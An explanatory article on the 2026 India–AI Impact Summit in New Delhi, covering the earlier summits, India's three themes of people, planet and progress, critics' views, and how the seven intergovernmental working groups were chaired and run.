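# The AI Impact Summit 2026 agenda: people, planet, progress and the seven working groups

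## The summit series and India's role as host

The Indian government hosted the India–AI Impact Summit, an international meeting on artificial intelligence (AI), in New Delhi from 16 to 20 February 2026. It was the fourth in a series of summits at which governments, AI companies and researchers have tried to agree on how to handle the technology. The organisers built the agenda on three themes (people, planet and progress), and seven working groups of governments prepared the results. The summit's main text, the New Delhi Declaration, creates no legal duty for those who endorse it. It had 88 endorsements from countries and international organisations when India announced it on 21 February, according to the state broadcaster's report *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (News On AIR, 2026).

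### Bletchley Park, Seoul and Paris

The series began on 1 and 2 November 2023 at Bletchley Park, the English estate where British codebreakers worked in the Second World War. Britain called the meeting the AI Safety Summit and focused it on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States, China and India, and the European Union agreed on the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), warning that such models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or unintentional. According to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*, several AI firms also agreed to let Britain's new AI Safety Institute test their models before release, and the governments backed a review of the science of AI risk led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

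South Korea and the UK hosted the second summit on 21 and 22 May 2024, with many participants joining online. Ten countries and the EU signed the leaders' text, and 27 countries and the EU signed a ministerial one, according to the Australian Department of Industry's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). India, China, Brazil and South Africa did not sign the leaders' text. The ministers promised to work out shared thresholds for severe risks, such as a model helping someone build biological or chemical weapons, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. Sixteen companies also made voluntary promises, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and more organisations joined later.

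By the third summit, in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, the agenda had widened considerably. France named the summit the AI Action Summit, and India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, co-chaired it with President Emmanuel Macron. Participants discussed jobs, open models, access to AI for poorer countries and, for the first time at one of these summits, AI's energy use. Founding members launched a platform to support AI projects in the public interest. The copy of the closing statement from the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) lists 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission at the end.

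The United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign. A British spokesperson said that the government agreed with much of the statement but wanted more practical clarity on global governance and closer attention to national security, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told the BBC that he found it difficult to pinpoint what the government disagreed with in the text. The American reasons are less clear. Vice President JD Vance warned in his Paris speech that too much regulation could kill a young industry. Officials in Washington reportedly also disliked the statement's emphasis on multilateralism and its references to inclusivity and diversity, according to *France’s AI Action Summit*, a briefing from the Washington think tank CSIS. The statement therefore lacked the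 support of the country with most of the leading AI companies and the country that started the series, which left an awkward gap for India, the next host. Both countries endorsed the New Delhi text a year later.

Some accounts call New Delhi the third summit, probably because they leave out Seoul, which first appeared as a "mini virtual summit" in the UK government's *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023). Another error matters more because it contradicts India's claim to be the first host from the developing world. StratNews Global's *India Preps for First Global South AI Summit* lists Kigali, the capital of Rwanda, among the earlier hosts. The Kigali meeting was never part of this series. The governments in Paris mentioned it only as one of several other AI events on the calendar, alongside a UNESCO forum on ethics.

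### From co-chair to host

India's role as host followed directly from the Paris summit. Macron invited Modi to co-chair that summit, and the Indian foreign ministry announced his acceptance at a press briefing (NDTV, *PM Modi to participate as co-chair at AI summit in France*). Modi gave the opening address at the plenary on 11 February. According to his office's summary of the speech (PMIndia, *AI is writing the code for humanity in this century*), he argued that governance was about promoting innovation as well as managing risk. He also asked for access to AI for everyone, above all in the Global South, the developing and emerging economies mostly in Africa, Asia and Latin America.

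Modi also told the audience that India would "be happy to host the next AI summit", and Macron's office then confirmed that it would, according to NDTV's *India To Host Next AI Summit* (2025). France welcomed the plan the next day in a joint statement released by the Embassy of India, Paris (2025). The series had worked roughly this way before, with participants leaving Bletchley knowing that South Korea and France would host the next summits. The date took longer to settle. S. Krishnan, the top civil servant in India's technology ministry, first spoke of a summit "later this year", meaning 2025, in Odisha Bytes' *India to host next global AI summit later this year*.

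Krishnan's ministry, the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY), sets India's policy on AI and digital technology and organised the summit. The IndiaAI Mission, a government programme under the ministry, funds computing power, datasets, Indian-built models, skills, start-ups and safety work. The cabinet approved the Mission on 7 March 2024 for five years, with a budget of about 104 billion rupees (a little over a billion US dollars), according to a parliamentary answer in the upper house (Rajya Sabha, 2024).

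About 44% of that money is for compute, the processing power that developers need to train and run AI models, and about 2% is for the datasets platform. Most compute comes from specialised chips, chiefly graphics processing units (GPUs). The government first planned for 10,000 or more GPUs (PMIndia, *Cabinet approves ambitious IndiaAI mission to strengthen the AI innovation ecosystem*), and by December 2025 it had brought in over 38,000, according to its Press Information Bureau. At the summit, India announced a target of 100,000 by the end of 2026.

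The Mission's budget helps to explain the summit's agenda. The Press Information Bureau's January backgrounder, *India-AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026), states that the Mission "shapes the core themes of the Summit" and names compute, datasets, models, skills and support for start-ups. India was spending public money on these areas at home and then asked other governments to treat them as matters for international cooperation.

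### Why "first in the Global South" mattered

The same backgrounder opens with the claim that this would be the first global AI summit in the Global South, and ministers repeated it all week. Developing countries had attended since the first summit at Bletchley Park, where Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda were all present, but India's point was that none of them had set the agenda.

*India Prepares for February 2026 AI Impact Summit*, from the Indian defence think tank IDSA, reviews earlier attempts to set international AI principles. The best-known set came in 2019 from the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, and most of Africa and the Asia-Pacific does not adhere to it. *For People, Planet, and Progress*, by Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026) at the think tank Carnegie India, similarly argues that a summit host from the Global South could ask who controls the resources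 that AI development depends on, and whether AI rules will serve countries that mostly adopt the technology or only those that build it. The United States and China together control roughly 90% of the world's AI computing infrastructure, according to Nolan (2026) in the *Fortune* article *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*.

India also had its own interests, which don't always coincide with those of Kenya or Indonesia. The January backgrounder describes the summit as a way to make India "a global hub for AI innovation and deployment". The technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said during the summit week that India expected more than $200 billion of investment in AI and related technology over two years. Singh and colleagues describe India's aim as a "third way" between the major AI powers that also advances the priorities of the developing world. That is a fair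 description of the ambition, but a country with 38,000 public GPUs and strong investor interest is an unusual spokesman for countries that lack such resources.

### Safety, action, impact

The hosts chose the names of their summits with some care. Britain held the AI Safety Summit, France the AI Action Summit and India the AI Impact Summit, while the title of Seoul's summit named no theme. "Safety" referred to what the most capable models might do wrong, "action" to projects and investment, and "impact" to the use of existing AI in farming, health care, schools and public services. Jitin Prasada, the junior minister at MeitY, told parliament in December 2025 that the Indian summit would produce recommendations "rather than framing immediate binding regulations" (Press Information Bureau, 2025).

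The word "safety" is missing from the New Delhi Declaration, but the shift away from it began earlier, in richer countries. The IDSA analysts report that critics had already accused the Seoul organisers of diluting the safety agenda with innovation and inclusion, and they credit France with steering the series away from that agenda. Days after the Paris summit, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The United States turned its own safety institute into a Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June. Some policymakers in New Delhi told Nolan that the event continued a turn from governance to commerce that had begun in Paris, and that it often felt more like a trade fair than a diplomatic gathering.

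The development agenda goes back to the first summit, at Bletchley, where governments welcomed policies to help developing countries build AI capacity and to close the digital divide. The paragraph on these policies attracted much less attention than the one about catastrophe, but India made them a priority for the 2026 summit.

### The programme and the crowd

Most of the summit took place at Bharat Mandapam, a convention centre in New Delhi. The order of events below follows IndiaAI's *Agenda* and the day-by-day plan in NDTV's *India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026). Talks and panel discussions ran on all five days.

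| Day | Main events |
|---|---|
| Monday 16 February | Modi opens the AI Impact Expo |
| Tuesday 17 February | Release of six casebooks on uses of AI, from health to agriculture; seminar on applied AI; challenge finals |
| Wednesday 18 February | Research symposium; industry sessions; summit dinner |
| Thursday 19 February | Opening ceremony; leaders' plenary; round table of chief executives |
| Friday 20 February | Council of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI); planned adoption of the declaration |

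The event formally opened on its fourth day. Until then it consisted of an exhibition, a set of contests and a research meeting. Diplomacy filled only the last two days, so some accounts date the summit itself to 19 and 20 February. The council of GPAI, a group of governments that work together on responsible AI, closed the programme. GPAI's members include India but not China.

The expo covered more than 70,000 square metres, with 13 country pavilions and room for over 600 start-ups, according to PMIndia's *PM to inaugurate India AI Impact Expo 2026 on 16th February*. The organisers closed it to the general public on the 19th, when the leaders came, and extended it by a day to Saturday 21 February, as News On AIR's *Govt extends India AI Impact Expo to Feb 21* (2026) reported. Official pages that date the summit from 16 to 21 February include that extra day. Nolan reports that people expected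 the declaration on Friday, but it came out late on Saturday.

The challenges were three competitions for AI applications: one open to everyone, one for women and one for people aged 13 to 21. They drew over 4,650 entries from more than 60 countries, and judges picked 70 teams for the finals, according to Hindu Dayashankar's *Over 20 Heads of State, 60 Ministers, and 500 Global AI Leaders*. That article dates the finals to 16 and 17 February, while the published plan lists sessions of the women's challenge on 17 and 18 February.

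NeGD's *India AI Impact Summit 2026*, a page from the government's e-governance division, reports about 600,000 in-person attendees, over 900,000 live stream views, and delegations from more than 100 countries and 20 international organisations. These are the host's own figures, and most of the in-person attendees were visitors to the expo. News On AIR's *India AI Impact Summit 2026 concludes with strong global endorsement* (2026) reported that Vaishnaw had put the number of expo visitors at more than 500,000 by the closing press conference on the 20th.

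The foreign ministry's tally of 20 world leaders and 45 ministerial-level delegations, reported in Digital Watch's *Press Briefing by HMIT Ashwani Vaishnav on AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026), is a better guide to diplomatic attendance. These figures also vary a little between sources. Singh and colleagues count 22 heads of state or government, and Open's *Ashwini Vaishnaw Highlights Multilingual AI and Data Centre Push at Impact Summit* (2026) lists 118 participating countries, compared with the foreign ministry's 100.

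## The three themes: people, planet and progress

Namgya Khampa, India's deputy chief of mission in Washington, presented the agenda to an American audience about a month before the summit. Khampa said India wanted to shift the global discussion of AI from principles to practical outcomes, according to *India’s AI summit to focus on people, planet, progress*, an agency report in The Morung Express. The three themes reflected a vision of "AI for all", in which AI should empower people rather than marginalise them, use resources efficiently and support fair economic growth, particularly in health care, education, agriculture and public services.

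Khampa gave the speech as the keynote of a discussion at the US Senate on 15 January 2026, according to ORF America's *U.S.-India Strategic Cooperation on AI*. ORF America, a Washington think tank, organised the discussion with the Indian embassy and the Special Competitive Studies Project, and it counted as an official pre-summit event. An agency report on LatestLY (2026) puts it on Friday, which was the 16th, but the organiser's date is safer. The speech is easy to confuse with one that Khampa's superior, Ambassador Vinay Mohan Kwatra, gave a week later at the Brookings Institution. Kwatra spoke of moving "from principles to practice", according to the transcript of Brookings' *On the Road to the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), so the phrase was evidently the embassy's standard line.

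Khampa pointed to India's digital public infrastructure as evidence that the country could deliver practical outcomes. This infrastructure consists of shared digital systems that the state promotes and other services build on, such as Aadhaar for digital identity and the Unified Payments Interface (UPI) for payments. Khampa said these platforms had widened access to public services, finance and identity for more than 1.4 billion Indians, and called AI a "force multiplier" on top of them. At Brookings, Kwatra suggested that the cost of each additional use was probably zero, or even negative if the benefit to society is counted. This is good evidence that India can spread a technology quickly and cheaply, but it doesn't show how well AI will work once deployed.

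Some of the message was clearly aimed at Washington. Khampa offered India, with its many languages and huge platforms, as a place to test advanced American uses of AI before companies took them to the rest of the world. The moderator, Dhruva Jaishankar of ORF America, warned that if democratic countries did not offer developing countries affordable and trustworthy AI, others would.

### How the definitions changed

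In June 2025 the government asked citizens, researchers and companies to suggest themes for the summit, in MyGov's *Public Consultation* (2025). The invitation mentioned "inclusive growth, social development, and a healthier planet", which is already close to the final three themes. Hundreds of people replied, with ideas ranging from traffic cameras to AI lessons in schools, but it is unclear how much their suggestions influenced the choice. MeitY presented the three themes and the seven working groups on 18 September 2025, together with the summit's logo, according to NeGD.

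The organisers' background note defines the themes most fully. The note is undated, but its short names for the working groups match those in the September presentation. The organisers call the themes sutras, a Sanskrit word for guiding principles or threads.

Under the "people" theme, AI must serve humanity in all its diversity, respect cultural identities, preserve human dignity and leave no one behind. The organisers aim to foster human development in a world with AI, to make AI systems multilingual, gender-equitable, accessible and suited to local cultures, and to establish frameworks for safe and trusted use.

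The "planet" theme aims to make AI less resource-intensive and to use it to speed up work on climate resilience, environmental protection and scientific discovery. These aims can conflict because using AI more for this work increases demand for power. The organisers ask that AI contribute to sustainability goals rather than compromise them, but they don't explain how to weigh the two aims against each other.

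"Progress" means that the benefits of AI should reach people fairly, match global development priorities and raise productivity. The organisers propose widening access to datasets, computing infrastructure and advanced models, and using AI more in health care, education, governance and agriculture.

On 8 February 2026, eight days before the summit opened, the government shortened each definition to one sentence in the Press Information Bureau's *Seven Chakras of the India–AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026). "Chakra" is the organisers' Sanskrit name for a working group.

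| Theme | Kept from the background note | Dropped | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Human-centred AI, trust, benefits for everyone | Cultural identity, dignity, languages, gender, accessibility, safety | Rights, access to services |
| Planet | Efficient use of resources, AI for climate and environment | Scientific discovery, influence on biological systems | Explicit mention of energy efficiency |
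| Progress | Inclusive growth, productivity, development | Shared AI resources, the AI divide, the list of sectors | Innovation, capacity building |

Most of the missing material was probably cut to save space. The same document still covers science, safety and access to AI resources, but under individual working groups. IndiaAI's *About the Summit*, a middle-length version on the summit's website, had already dropped scientific discovery from "planet" but kept dignity, safety and shared AI resources. Kwatra's explanation of the themes at Brookings follows this version closely, in places almost word for word.

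The background note does not mention rights at all, so lack of space can't explain the promise of AI that "safeguards rights". This promise is the most important addition, but the government did not specify which rights it meant or who would protect them. The document that makes the promise does not mention rights again in its descriptions of the seven groups.

The change to the definition of "people" also matters. The earlier definition mentioned both safety and trust, but the February sentence mentions only trust. Governments left the word "safety" out of the New Delhi Declaration too.

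### Which working groups belong to which theme

Neither the background note nor the February document assigns the working groups to themes. The definitions in the note nevertheless suggest a division of three, two and two:

- **People:** skills (which the organisers call human capital), inclusion, and safe and trusted AI.
- **Planet:** energy-efficient AI (resilience) and science.
- **Progress:** access to AI resources and social good.

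The three aims under "people" correspond directly to three of the groups, and the background note lists all seven groups in this order. The division is still an inference, because the organisers wrote only that the themes would "permeate" the work leading up to the summit through the seven groups. Skills arguably belong as much to progress as to people.

The February wording supports the division less well. Its definition of "planet" omits scientific discovery, so the science group has no obvious theme. The group on access to AI resources now fits "progress" only through general phrases such as "capacity building".

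Other analysts, Singh and colleagues, group the topics differently. They discuss skills and inclusion under "people", and the energy demands of AI under "planet". Under "progress" they put access to resources and a platform for sharing successful uses of AI. They don't assign either safe and trusted AI or science to a theme.

The Indian government did not apply the themes consistently either. The Press Information Bureau's backgrounder of 21 January put telemedicine, personalised learning and fraud detection under "people", crop prediction and farming drones under "planet", and translated court judgments and food delivery under "progress". The background note put health care, education and agriculture all under "progress". The inconsistency did little practical harm because the co-chairs led working groups rather than themes, and those groups prepared the outputs.

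### The AI Now Institute's criticism

On 15 January, the AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the AI industry, published an essay titled *The India AI Impact Summit 2026*. Deshmukh, Kak and colleagues (2026) wrote that the summit's broad themes "can appear unfocused", and misnamed them "People, Power, and Planet". They were mainly concerned about power, and expected the summit to present democratisation, climate and development "in a defanged form" that would keep countries dependent on the companies and governments that already dominate AI.

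The argument depends on the difference between access to AI and control over it. A programme to "democratise" AI might challenge a few large companies' control of compute and data, or it might just bring those companies more users. Work on linguistic diversity could make the leading chatbots usable in more languages or support local alternatives to them. Deshmukh and colleagues doubted that Indian start-ups would be more than "barnacles on the hull of Big Tech companies" while those companies controlled the underlying models and infrastructure.

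In the background note, the organisers complain that "select nations and corporations" hold AI resources and capabilities, and they return to this concentration when they describe the groups on inclusion and on access to resources. But they treat it mainly as a cause of poorly fitting products. In their account, developers in a few places use limited data, so their systems reflect the languages and circumstances of those places. If that is the problem, wider access to data, compute and models is a sensible remedy. The criticism about concentration is still largely right, because wider access would not change who owns the infrastructure, and the organisers propose no limits on what dominant companies may do with it.

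It is less fair on jobs, where the organisers acknowledge that AI may displace workers, make skills obsolete and widen inequality, and call for mechanisms to share productivity gains broadly. Sharing those gains goes beyond giving everyone an AI tool, but their more concrete ideas are about AI literacy and training. They also leave out the people in developing countries who label data and moderate content for AI companies, whom Deshmukh and colleagues count among those who suffer the technology's hidden harms.

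The organisers warn of "exponential increases in energy consumption", but mostly because high demand prevents countries with weak infrastructure from using AI. Deshmukh and colleagues are concerned about data centres taking land, energy and water from places that are already short of them. The background note mentions neither land nor water. More efficient models would ease the organisers' problem considerably. They would help less with these shortages, since cheaper AI may lead to more use and companies would still need somewhere to build data centres.

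Deshmukh and colleagues also objected that India preferred technical tools and voluntary rules to enforceable regulation. The background note supports their claim. It advises against relying solely on "regulatory instruments that may stifle innovation" and instead proposes giving countries technical means of overseeing AI.

Another of their claims soon went out of date. They wrote that India's own ambitions for digital sovereignty, meaning control over the technology it depends on, were absent from official summit documents. A week later, Kwatra told an audience at Brookings that India should build sovereign AI, and cited a model that Indian developers had trained from scratch on 22 Indian languages. In February the Press Information Bureau listed digital sovereignty among India's national priorities and described a secure cluster of 3,000 GPUs for "sovereign and strategic" uses.

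The sharpest disagreement is about the digital systems that Khampa praised. According to Deshmukh and colleagues, many applications of this infrastructure have enabled surveillance, and automated welfare decisions have locked people out of benefits with little accountability. They add that Google Pay and Walmart-owned PhonePe dominate India's open payment system, despite the government's talk of an alternative to large technology companies. These criticisms are compatible with Khampa's figures, since a system that reaches 1.4 billion people would still fail 14 million of them at an error rate of 1%. The organisers promised "concrete, measurable impact" but included no measure or target in the definitions of the themes, so the definitions can't be used to distinguish wide reach from actual benefit.

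Singh and colleagues view the framing more favourably. They argue that India gave skills, languages and inclusion an institutional weight they had lacked at earlier summits by making them part of the formal agenda. ORF America's *Impact, Development, and Deployment*, written after the event, notes that leaders repeated the three themes all week, but warns that achieving them will take joint investment and that poor connectivity and regulatory barriers make private investors hesitate.

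The AI Now Institute went on to interview twelve people, including the journalist Karen Hao and the AI researcher Timnit Gebru, about concrete alternatives. After the summit, it wrote that the word "impact" might still offer critics "a narrow opening". Its follow-up, *Reframing Impact Beyond Impact Lingo* (2026), contrasts the experiences of data workers with abstract talk about the future of work and cites local resistance to data centres in Chile, Canada and several US states.

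### The OECD's comparison

The OECD was much more comfortable with the themes. *Turning AI ambition into action*, a post on its AI website, says they "align closely" with its approach to trustworthy, human-centred AI, as reflected in its AI principles and the work of GPAI. The post carries a disclaimer that its opinions are not necessarily those of the OECD or its members. It is also a partner's assessment, since the OECD took part in the summit with several events and was helping the working group on skills.

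The paper makes the comparison theme by theme, without matching the themes to individual principles. It connects "people" with skills, jobs, public services and users' rights. Under "planet", it stresses that AI's demand for energy and other resources is often growing in regions already under environmental stress. This is closer to the AI Now Institute's concern than the Indian background note is.

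The match is weakest for "progress". The paper describes this as the theme where the summit could make its most distinctive contribution, but interprets it as helping governments to build, buy, evaluate and oversee AI, and recommends the OECD's own tools for this. The Indian organisers had defined "progress" as a fair distribution of benefits and wider access to data, compute and models. A government could become very good at buying and overseeing AI and still depend entirely on foreign companies for it.

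## How the seven working groups were formed and run

The three themes were too general to negotiate over, so the working groups had to turn them into documents and platforms that governments could accept. They had about fifteen weeks, from their first online meetings in the week of 3 November 2025 to the presentation of their outputs on 18 February 2026.

### From public consultation to seven topics

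The process began with the public consultation of June 2025, which drew over 600 responses from citizens. The responses probably had little influence on the three themes. That same month, Abhishek Agarwal opened a session for the organisers at the UN's yearly Internet Governance Forum (IGF) in Oslo and said that the prime minister had recently set out people, planet and progress as the summit's focus (IGF, *Open Forum #82 Catalyzing Equitable AI Impact*, transcript, 2025). The responses could have had more effect on the seven topics, which MeitY did not present until September.

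The organisers also engaged with over 500 organisations and held sessions in Paris, Berlin, Oslo, Tokyo and Cape Town, according to Carnegie India's *Global Technology Summit Innovation Dialogue 2025 Report* (2025). "Engaged" is a broad term here, as the government gave official status to many events run by others, some only loosely connected to the working groups. IndiaAI's *AI for Economic Growth & Social Good Working Group*, a page on the summit's website, lists related events that include a coding workshop at a military medical college and a London round table for about 20 leaders. IndiaAI's *Resilience, Innovation, & Efficiency Working Group* lists the event at which Google announced a $15 billion AI hub in the Indian city of Visakhapatnam. Both pages also let anyone send the group suggestions of up to 2,000 characters, or roughly 300 words.

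Some observers thought seven topics were too many. Nicolas Miailhe, a co-founder of the governance dialogue group AI Safety Connect, worried that they would dilute what had started at Bletchley, and suggested that a good consultant would advise pushing one thing, "maybe two". Abhishek Singh, the head of the IndiaAI Mission, rejected the charge that the summit lacked focus and called the agenda "quite wide and comprehensive". Both spoke to Transformer for *India's AI summit is trying to do too much*. After the summit, the British advocacy group Global Partners Digital complained in *The AI Governance Void* (2026) that virtually every AI topic had appeared in the programme. The groups worked in parallel, so the number of topics need not have slowed any of them down. The breadth was more of a problem at the end, when governments had to fit all seven topics into a single declaration.

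Three of the groups took longer names between September 2025 and February 2026. Inclusion, Resilience and Social Good, as they were called in Digital India's *Government of India Unveils the Logo and Key Flagship Initiatives* (2025), became Inclusion for Social Empowerment; Resilience, Innovation and Efficiency; and AI for Economic Growth and Social Good. The second new name is clearer, because the organisers' background note had used "resilience" mainly for energy-efficient AI, which few readers would have guessed from the word alone. The group's IndiaAI page also covers AI's water use.

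Adding "economic growth" changed the last group's purpose more. The background note had described a group that would spread proven uses of AI in public interest sectors, and the later name added productivity and growth to that purpose. Officials never quite settled the wording. In its February explainer, the Press Information Bureau called the group "AI for Economic Development & Social Good" in one place and "AI for Economic Growth and Social Good" in another. The other four groups kept their names until the summit, when the declaration replaced "safe" with "secure".

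### Chairs and partner countries

An Indian co-chair and partner countries led each group. The groups met in seven Indian cities, and people could attend in person or online.

| Working group | Indian co-chair | Partner countries | Hybrid meeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human Capital | T. G. Sitharam, chairman of the national council for technical education | Philippines, Rwanda | Guwahati, 5–6 January 2026 |
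| Inclusion for Social Empowerment | Rajesh Aggarwal, chief secretary of the state of Maharashtra | Nigeria, Switzerland | Hyderabad, 16 January 2026 |
| Safe and Trusted AI | Balaraman Ravindran, professor at IIT Madras | Brazil, Japan | Chennai, 11 December 2025 |
| Science | Abhay Karandikar, secretary of the Department of Science and Technology | Canada, Singapore | Mumbai, 8 January 2026 |
| Resilience, Innovation and Efficiency | Pankaj Agarwal, secretary of the Ministry of Power | France, United Arab Emirates | Bengaluru, 20 January 2026 |
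| Democratizing AI Resources | Saurabh Garg, secretary of the statistics ministry | Egypt, Kenya | Bhubaneswar, 18–19 December 2025 |
| AI for Economic Growth and Social Good | Debjani Ghosh, distinguished fellow at the government think tank NITI Aayog | Indonesia, Netherlands | Lucknow, 12 January 2026 |

A few entries are less certain than the rest. The Bhubaneswar dates come from an unofficial list on the Sunil Abraham website. That list also names Ajay Kumar Sood, the government's principal scientific adviser, as the science group's Indian co-chair. IndiaAI's *Science Working Group* and the Press Information Bureau's official release on the Mumbai meeting (2026) both name Karandikar instead, so the list is probably wrong on that point. For the resilience group, IndiaAI's page names only France, while the organisers' November 2025 overview also names the United Arab Emirates.

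The unofficial list names Rajesh Aggarwal as the national government's top civil servant for disability policy, but AI Spectrum India's *India pushes inclusive AI ahead of Impact Summit 2026* reports that Aggarwal addressed the Hyderabad meeting as the group's chair and gives his title as chief secretary of Maharashtra. Aggarwal had probably changed jobs in the meantime.

The organisers mostly kept to their plans for the meetings, but they moved the economic growth group's meeting from Kanpur to Lucknow, the state capital. They had tentatively planned the resilience group's meeting for Bengaluru between 16 and 20 January, and Digital India's *AI Impact Summit Working Group Meeting in Bengaluru* lists it on 20 January at the Indian Institute of Science.

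None of the Indian co-chairs came from MeitY, although the ministry was organising the summit. Most were senior officials from the parts of government that would have to act on their group's topic, such as the power ministry for energy use. Several also brought perspectives from earlier jobs. Garg had run the agency behind the Aadhaar identity system, according to Carnegie India, and Ghosh had led both Intel's South Asia business and Nasscom, India's main technology industry association.

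Neither the United States nor China co-chaired a group, which left room for smaller countries. India, Egypt and Kenya, none of which has a leading AI company, led the group on access to AI resources. The countries asking for access therefore controlled the discussion, but the main owners of chips and models had no part in leading it. The science group had two rich partner countries, Canada and Singapore. France hosted the previous summit and Switzerland will host the next one, in 2027, so including them as co-chairs gave the series a little continuity, which it otherwise lacks.

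### From the first meetings to the final outputs

The organisers planned at least three virtual meetings and one hybrid meeting for each group. The Indian embassy in Budapest posted the invitation to one of the first on its website, as the Government of India's *Administrative Circular for the 1st Virtual Meeting of the Democratizing AI Resources* working group. The meeting was planned for 6 November 2025 and was to last 90 minutes. After welcomes and an introduction to the summit, the organisers would present the group's priorities and deliverables for ten minutes and leave 55 minutes for open discussion.

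Only governments and international organisations were invited. Delegates received an issue note with three questions: how cooperation could make AI resources cheaper and easier to get, how countries could pool infrastructure, and what richer countries, development institutions and technology companies should contribute. Written comments were due a week later, on 13 November.

A week is a short time for a government, especially a small one, to consult several ministries. Spending ten minutes on deliverables at a first meeting suggests that the organisers already had a fairly clear idea of what they wanted. But the questions were open enough for countries to change the details, and they had more chances to do so at later meetings.

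The groups then worked towards "zero drafts", the diplomatic term for first full texts that negotiators then amend. The drafts were apparently still open to ideas in mid-December. Carnegie India held a conference with the Indian foreign ministry on 10 and 11 December and hoped the discussions would contribute to the drafts.

The Chennai meeting on safe and trusted AI took place over the same days. The Press Information Bureau (2025) announced an inauguration on the evening of 10 December, followed the next day by a full programme of talks and a closed-door meeting of the working group. The detailed agenda in CeRAI's *IndiaAI Impact Summit 2026*, from the responsible AI centre at IIT Madras, also lists two closed round tables of about 20 people. One dealt with the AI Safety Commons, which later became one of the group's outputs. A public panel on AI governance was scheduled for the same hour,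 with provisional speakers from Microsoft, Anthropic and two Indian research organisations. The outside speakers on that panel therefore could not also attend the round table on the Commons.

The last hybrid meeting, in Bengaluru, left just over four weeks before the outputs were due. By 6 February, the Brazilian research organisation Data Privacy Brasil could tell other civil society groups that the safety group had two products, the commons and a guidance note (*AI Impact Summit 2026*, 2026). On 18 February, the third day of the summit, the programme opened with a session on the main deliverables of all the groups, according to Digital India's *India’s vision for responsible innovation is guiding light for Global AI journey* (2026). The leaders arrived for the opening ceremony the next day, so the session presented finished work, with little time left to negotiate over it.

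Marília Maciel, a digital policy analyst, sees the whole arrangement as a weakness. Digital Watch's *The New Delhi AI Summit between inclusion and fragmentation* summarises Maciel's view that many Indian priorities ended up in working groups and voluntary initiatives instead of strong political commitments. That is true, but the alternative may have been no agreement at all. The United States had refused to sign even the non-binding statement in Paris, and a voluntary platform lets a government endorse the idea and decide later whether to take part.

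### What "over 100 countries" can mean

Officials have stressed the number of countries involved. The Press Information Bureau wrote in February that over 100 countries had "engaged" through the working groups. Speaking earlier in Chennai, Mohammad Safirulla, a director at the IndiaAI Mission, made the stronger claim that each group brought together experts from "112 countries and international organisations", according to IIT Madras.

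The second claim is hard to reconcile with an account from one of the co-chairs. In *Can AI Resources Be Democratized?*, a Carnegie India podcast episode, Singh and Garg (2026) say that Garg's group included over 30 countries and several international organisations. If the other groups were of similar size, the seven had around 210 places for countries in total, which a hundred countries could fill by joining about two groups each. The figure of over 100 is therefore believable as a total across all the groups, but not as the size of each one. Safirulla's 112 may also include the international organisations, in which case the number of countries was lower.

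"Engaged" is also a weak verb. A country could have engaged by sending an official to a single 90-minute video call, and the figure doesn't show how many sent written comments or attended in person. It also cannot mean that over 100 governments approved the outputs. The declaration had only 88 initial endorsers, some of them international organisations, so at least a dozen of the countries that had engaged had not yet endorsed it. The broad invitation still mattered to countries that earlier hosts had left out.

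### An international agenda with Indian examples

The explainer of 8 February was the government's main public guide to the seven groups. It explains each group's purpose in a sentence or two, then lists achievements, nearly all of them Indian. Under human capital, it lists India's support for 500 doctoral students, 5,000 postgraduates and 8,000 undergraduates in AI. The entry on inclusion describes a chatbot that answers over 20,000 questions a day from farmers about a government income scheme, and the one on safe and trusted AI mentions 13 Indian projects to build responsible AI tools. The government did not list the partner countries co-chairing the groups or describe the outputs they were about to present.

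The entry for the resilience group, which worked on energy-efficient AI, is the strangest. Under the heading "Measurable Outcomes in Efficient AI Development", the government reported that India's data centre capacity would grow from about 960 megawatts to 9.2 gigawatts by 2030, and listed investments by Microsoft, Amazon and Google. This almost tenfold increase in capacity doesn't measure efficiency, though it may be good for the Indian economy.

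The working groups were preparing international agreements, and their seven topics were also meant to help the government advertise its own programmes and attract investors. Abhishek Singh told Transformer that one of the summit's three main goals was "projecting India as the service provider for AI for the whole world".

The two purposes can support each other. A government that has built a cheap public computing service can offer practical help to countries that want one. The purposes conflict when a group has to point out problems, because a host that wants investment has a reason to present rising demand for data centres as a success. Kenya or Egypt might reasonably ask whether a shared platform would help them build their own systems or mostly bring customers to Indian ones.

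### Who was heard

Singh and Garg present Garg's account of the process, which is its most detailed defence. They say the organisers designed the group to work from the bottom up, rather than start from the positions of the countries that already lead in AI. Its agenda came from consultations, bilateral talks and deliberate outreach beyond official channels. The concerns raised were consistently about compute in too few hands, poor access to good data and dependence on foreign platforms. The organisers had described much the same problems in their background note before the group first met. This may mean that India had correctly judged what concerned developing countries, but it also means that the consultation did little to change the agenda.

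Independent evidence of the outreach comes from IT for Change, an Indian advocacy organisation that is often critical of large technology companies. It reports taking part in three consultations that the chairs held, on human capital, resilience and access to AI resources. Companies had access too. Garg also attended a closed-door round table with a senior vice president of the chip maker AMD, according to *Empowering Global AI Access* from USISPF, a body that promotes business between the United States and India. AMD sells the kind of chips whose price and supply Garg's group was discussing. A chair has good reasons to talk to such a company, but a closed meeting makes it hard for outsiders to judge how much influence the company had.

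Data Privacy Brasil complained that civil society had no formal way to take part and depended on informal diplomacy and personal networks. That is slightly too strong, given the online forms and the chairs' consultations. The organisation complained more convincingly that, less than two weeks before the summit, it was still unclear how the negotiators would consider civil society's contributions in the final declaration.

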